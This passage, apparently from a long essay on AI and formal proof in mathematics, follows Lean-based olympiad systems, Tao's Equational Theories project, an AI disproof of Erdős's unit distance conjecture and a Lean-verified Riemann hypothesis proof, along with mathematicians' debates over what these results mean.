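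Aristotle's work on a 2025 problem about sequences shows why that difference matters. In an informal draft, the system used "decreasing" for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point, which left a gap in its argument. It repaired the gap when it translated the draft into Lean. The Harmonic Team argue that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. The difficulty of checking wasn't a serious problem at the IMO, where the judges had only six problems to mark, but it supports Hartnett's case for formal verification.

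### Whether anyone won the Grand Challenge

None of these systems met all the original rules. AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle came closest because, outside geometry, each received its problems and gave its answers in Lean. People wrote the formal statements, which the rules allowed.

Geometry was the obstacle to winning a gold medal entirely in Lean. In 2025 a contestant needed five perfect solutions for gold. Aristotle produced four in Lean, and a separate geometry program produced the fifth, which a machine also checked, but not in Lean. Seed-Prover also used a separate program for geometry, which solved the same problem in two seconds once people had formulated it.

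The other rules would have excluded these systems anyway. AlphaProof took days on each problem, and Seed-Prover's most intensive search also runs for days. Harmonic published Aristotle's solutions and its geometry program, but in September 2025, after the contest, it still offered only early access to the full system.

The perfect scores of 2026 don't settle the matter. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry as a system built for competitions. The system turns each problem into a formal representation and uses outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing, but the article does not mention Lean. Xiaohongshu promised to release its model only after the contest.

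The nearest result to a win came at a different competition, the undergraduate Putnam exam. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company's system solved all 12 of the December 2025 problems in Lean, eight of them within the time limit.

### How the 2020 plan and forecasts held up

The best part of the Grand Challenge team's plan was the comparison with chess and Go. AlphaProof's search is adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered both games, and AlphaProof used Lean much as the team had intended.

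The first step, making Mathlib able to state every past IMO problem, fell years behind schedule. In September 2020 a member of the Lean community thought this was "just" a matter of adding many more definitions, but in 2024 Mathlib still had too little geometry.

The second and third steps turned out to be unnecessary. Formal proofs of past problems stayed scarce, and *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* counted them for only 6 of the 20 IMO problems in a standard test set. AlphaProof didn't need many because it practiced on 80 million statements and found its own proofs. People also didn't have to write down the strategies of good problem-solvers, which Selsam had found so hard to describe. They supplied problems and a way to check answers, rather than much of the insight, as the 2020 team had expected they would.

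De Moura's guess of zero was reasonable, since in 2020 Lean couldn't express some of the problems. Hartnett's suggestion that AI might compete from 2021 was at least three years too early, but he was right to add "not yet" to Buzzard's mistaken claim that computers could not have such ideas. Buzzard's suggestion about thousands of rejected ideas was the most accurate forecast in the article.

Nobody in the article expected language models to reach gold without Lean. The Grand Challenge team was wrong only in thinking that the winning system had to include a proof assistant. They had good reason to want one, since a system that learns by trial and error needs a reliable way to tell success from failure.

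### Hartnett's later account

Researchers were already working to combine Lean and AI when Hartnett began his book, in about 2024, although he has since said that the two "had nothing to do with each other" then. His own 2020 article is about a project to join them. OpenAI had trained a model on Lean proofs by 2022, and DeepMind was developing AlphaProof until July 2024. Hartnett's statement is wrong about AI research, and it makes the later combination of Lean and AI look more sudden than it was. It is closer to the truth if he meant the everyday work of mathematicians who used Lean. Tao's volunteers, for instance, formalized their theorem largely by hand in late 2023.

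He has also said that AI was still struggling with high-school competition problems "as recently as 2025." That was true of general language models early that year. Hubert and colleagues cite tests from that period in which such models did poorly at writing proofs, including one on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had already reached silver level in July 2024, and by late July 2025 the best language models were no longer struggling either.

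Specialists made similar mistakes. Hubert and colleagues wrote that the IMO had "so far remained out of reach" for current language models, but *Nature* published that sentence in November 2025, four months after two language models had reached gold level. Papers can take months to publish and books take longer, so both are likely to understate what AI can do by the time they come out.

### The gap between contests and research

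Hartnett wrote in 2020 that an AI system that excelled at the IMO would have matched "an important dimension of human cognition." The usual objection is that success on contest problems is little evidence of research ability, and some of the people who built these systems agree. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes a later version of ByteDance's prover, points out that IMO problems are designed to be solvable without knowledge of particular research papers, whereas progress in research usually depends on combining insights from many papers. A system would have to find the relevant papers, reason from them, and formalize both the papers and its new results.

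Hubert and colleagues add that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians keep inventing new ones and have to judge which are interesting. Selsam told Hartnett much the same thing in 2020, saying that the aim in Go is to find the best move, but in mathematics you first have to find the best game. Contestants, unlike researchers, also know that each problem has a solution they can reach in a few hours.

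Even so, the skills carried over to some extent. In the 2025 contest, Aristotle analyzed a game by introducing a function that appeared nowhere in the problem. Outside the contest, it made modest contributions to projects that people had designed. It found four false exercises in Tao's Lean version of his real analysis textbook and gave a counterexample to each, and it proved two lemmas for the Freiman-Ruzsa formalization that Tao had started.

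The objection was therefore right about what the contests measured but a poor guide to how soon AI would do research. The Seed-Prover team wrote in December 2025 that their system could not make significant contributions comparable to those of human experts. Within a year, other AI systems had proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades.

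## Finding new results in research mathematics

In two speeches in 2024, Tao described how he expected people and AI to do research together. Mathematicians would break a big problem into thousands of small ones. Language models would solve most of the easy ones and write the answers as formal proofs, Lean would check the proofs, and people would handle the rest. Tao gave AI the easy problems because the language models he had tried behaved like overconfident undergraduates who could not tell their good ideas from bad ones. The models did worst at the frontier of research, where there are few published results to learn from. According to Hartnett, Tao did not expect AI to replace mathematicians soon.

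### Equational Theories

On 25 September 2024, Tao announced a trial of this plan under the name Equational Theories. It concerned the laws that an operation such as addition can obey, like the commutative law (*x* + *y* = *y* + *x*) and the associative law ((*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*)). There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. (Hartnett writes "exactly four times", but the total includes shorter laws such as the commutative one.) For every pair of laws, Tao wanted to know whether any operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 such questions, or about 22 million.

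One small example can answer many of them. In rock-paper-scissors, an operation on the three moves can pick the winner of any two. The order doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But (rock + paper) + scissors is scissors, while rock + (paper + scissors) is rock, so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. Mathematicians call any set with an operation like this a magma. A magma that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 rules out 459,400 implications.

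Volunteers tested millions of small magmas with simple Python scripts and settled more than 99% of the questions within days. After a month, 238 questions were still open. That number fell to 138 by late November and about 30 by the new year. At the end of March 2025, the group had been stuck on the last four for several weeks, and many people had gradually left.

AI discovered very little of this. In Hartnett's account, scripts settled most of the implications. For the rest, volunteers used automated theorem provers, a kind of search program much older than language models, along with "old-fashioned human ingenuity." Language models were part of Tao's plan, but Hartnett doesn't credit them with settling any of the implications.

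Mathematicians also disagreed about whether the answers were worth having. Buzzard found the mathematics boring, though the social experiment fascinated him. Baez called the project a colossal waste of time, and added that he felt the same way about college football. But the volunteers came across something they named "magma cohomology", an odd relative of group cohomology, which describes when groups can be enlarged in certain ways. Baez, an expert on cohomology, told Tao he had never seen it before. So the project produced a new idea, although people had to notice it, and nobody yet knows whether it matters much. The project succeeded more clearly in organization, because Lean let strangers contribute without anyone checking their work by hand.

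### Hartnett's reporting in 2026

In April 2026, Publishers Weekly asked Hartnett whether Lean was close to making discoveries instead of just checking proofs. "It's happening already," he said, and named three startups, Math Inc., Harmonic and Axiom, that were combining AI with Lean to solve open problems. He said none of their results was "shaking the field" yet, but he thought the trend toward bigger discoveries was clear.

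He was right about the trend, but it moved faster than the book could be published. OpenAI announced the first result that did shake the field on 20 May, less than three weeks before the book came out. He told Breaking Math that there had been two changes in the story since he submitted the manuscript, and this was presumably one of them.

In July, Hartnett profiled Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto for Quanta Magazine. Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, largely for work connecting number theory and geometry. Hartnett describes three reactions to AI among mathematicians. Some still doubt that it is useful for serious research. Others, including Tao, imagine it as a powerful assistant. Tsimerman had become one of the best-known voices for a third view, that AI threatens the field itself. He told Hartnett that he expected AI to be "better than mathematicians at doing math" within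 two years.

He was already acting on that belief. He had stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional research project would prepare them for a career that might not exist. He was also moving his own research toward AI safety, where he thinks mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. He doubted that everyone would want to carry on, since he loves competing to solve hard problems first, and there is little joy in that if you always lose.

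Hours after the profile appeared, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Hartnett later posted that his article "reads like a requiem for a field." Tsimerman's forecast calls for some caution because he was about to join a company that benefits when people believe such forecasts. In an online discussion of the move, someone who knows him also warned against treating him as a barometer, because he is restless and likes to try new things. But he had given up students and put his career in doubt, so he evidently believed the forecast.

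### The unit distance conjecture

The result of 20 May answers a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid, suitably shrunk, has many pairs of points at distance 1. In a large grid of *n* points with whole-number coordinates, most points have 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size and those distances become 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any ε above 0, the number of pairs is at most about *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large.

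Most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved it. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points in the plane with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

The model's construction uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. It replaces the grid's whole-number coordinates with larger and larger number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon and Bloom (2026) explain that the main difficulty is controlling the root discriminant, which roughly measures how thinly spread a system's whole numbers are. The construction yields fewer unit distances as the root discriminant grows, so it needs infinitely many ever-larger systems whose root discriminants stay below a fixed limit. Number theorists already knew how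 to build such systems, for quite different purposes.

People posed the problem, developed the theory that the model used, and checked the proof by reading it. Nine mathematicians commented on the result in the companion paper, which also gave a shorter version of the argument. Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that. He has since written that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

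Human mathematicians quickly took it further. Senger (2026) records in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance* that by 27 May Will Sawin had shown that the exponent can be 1.014114. This gain is small in practice, because multiplying the number of points by 10⁵⁰ would multiply the guaranteed number of pairs per point by only about five. The best known upper limit is still *n*^(4/3), so the true exponent could lie anywhere between the two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, four mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

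Lean was used only afterwards. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal proof of 14,831 lines that assumes two older theorems from number theory. Its makers checked their statements of these theorems against the original sources by hand. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems. Lean therefore verifies the model's new argument, but not the two older theorems it depends on.

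This almost reverses the division of labor Tao had proposed, because the model found the hard idea and people tidied it up and worked out what else it could be used for.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The hypothesis amounts to saying that the error for numbers up to *x* never gets much bigger than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

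In his July profile of Tsimerman, Hartnett mentioned in passing that the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the original, "famously remains one of math's great unsolved problems," which stayed true for about four months. In August, Claude found a new result about the distribution of primes while trying and failing to prove the original hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Just before the proof came out, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many of them don't update their numbers often, but nobody's real estimate was anywhere near 2026.

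Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. His timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Unlike the unit distance result, the proof was a collaboration, and Alpöge's statement gives some idea of who did what.

The starting point was an older argument by Stepanov that proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. The argument depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point. For instance, (*x* − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2, and you can detect this by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the argument does not carry over to them.

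Alpöge saw that two different ideas could be combined in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the corresponding setting in the real problem. There they looked at theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could stand in for one extra order of vanishing. Claude suggested chaining together √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs." Claude then did most of the technical work, in areas where Alpöge admits he has little expertise, and "far outpaced" him near the end.

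*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Alpöge's account shows that his guidance mattered, but showing that it was necessary would take an attempt without him. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so expert guidance is not always needed, although none of those problems was as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis.

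The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post it, so there was no paper to read. Checking the proof took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran these checks with Claude's help, but the results came from ordinary proof checkers.

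The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, going through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was the easiest part to trust, since experts had written and vetted it for Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They ran on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

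### Counterexamples and theories

In July 2026 a commenter in the discussion of Tsimerman's move argued that AI's biggest results had all been counterexamples, sharper bounds or better algorithms, and that they revealed more about the psychology of mathematicians than about AI. The commenter's reasoning was that hardly anyone wants to spend six months looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that is probably true, so an AI system that can search indefinitely finds what people never looked for.

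This was a fair description of the results up to then, but it was already doubtful as an explanation, because the unit distance counterexample needed an idea from a distant field as well as patience. The November proof doesn't fit the explanation at all, because the Riemann hypothesis is a general statement that most mathematicians believed and that generations of them had tried hard to prove.

A better objection is that solving problems is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians often distinguish problem solvers from theory builders, who invent the concepts that others use to state and solve problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested in July that Tsimerman's style of solving difficult puzzles would suffer first, and that it was unclear whether AI would ever help with the deeper structures that interest Woit. Baez argued that mathematics was always an attempt to understand deep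 patterns, not a competition. He added that if AI gets better at that too, mathematics will have "moved on" rather than died.

Tsimerman does not fit neatly on one side of this distinction. His former adviser, Peter Sarnak, told Hartnett that Tsimerman is emphatically both a problem solver and a theory builder, and Tsimerman helped develop a framework that other geometers now use. He has done both kinds of work, and he thinks that AI will overtake him.

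The results so far leave the question open. People had posed both problems decades earlier, and Tao (2026) observes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof seems to draw on the full power of theories people built over recent decades. The proof may also contain new theory, but someone will have to extract it from the code. Claude's August result, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, is at least a hint of AI choosing its own direction. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

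Tsimerman's forecast therefore depends on what "doing math" includes. Two years now looks too cautious for proving theorems. The mathematician Sarah Hart wrote in October, before the Riemann proof, that AI had become better at this than almost all humans (Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*). There is much less evidence for or against the forecast when it comes to deciding which concepts are worth inventing.

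His worry about motivation has also begun to come true. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore." Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, thinks AI systems are clearly better than he is, but he still enjoys turning their proofs into simpler and more general ones. He compares this to playing the piano when a machine could play it better.

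### Proofs that nobody understands

Nobody yet understands the whole Riemann proof, and experts could not make sense of Alpöge's short summary either. One expert told Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

For some people this means the main work is still undone. A year before the proof, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof and would not care that it existed. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. The idea is older than the AI results. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems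 by themselves.

Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, replies that anyone who trusts Lean to verify proofs has to accept this one. She estimates that just reading the code would take more than 13 working years, but Lean checks it so that people don't have to. Knowing that the hypothesis is true is also useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold unconditionally.

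Both sides accept that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why, but they differ over whether to call the code a proof. How long the understanding takes matters more, and that varies a great deal. The unit distance proof arrived with a readable human version. Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how well people have digested them. A readable proof that the Euler equations for fluid flow can break down comes first, followed by a similar result for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, whose paper still needs proper writing, and then the Riemann proof. Alpöge intends to explain the Riemann argument and expects it to become much shorter, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that distilling its ideas will take years, according to Torres.

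Explaining proofs may become a larger part of the job, but mathematicians have mostly built careers on being the first to prove things. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, has taken a small step in that direction by requiring anyone who submits a paper to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.
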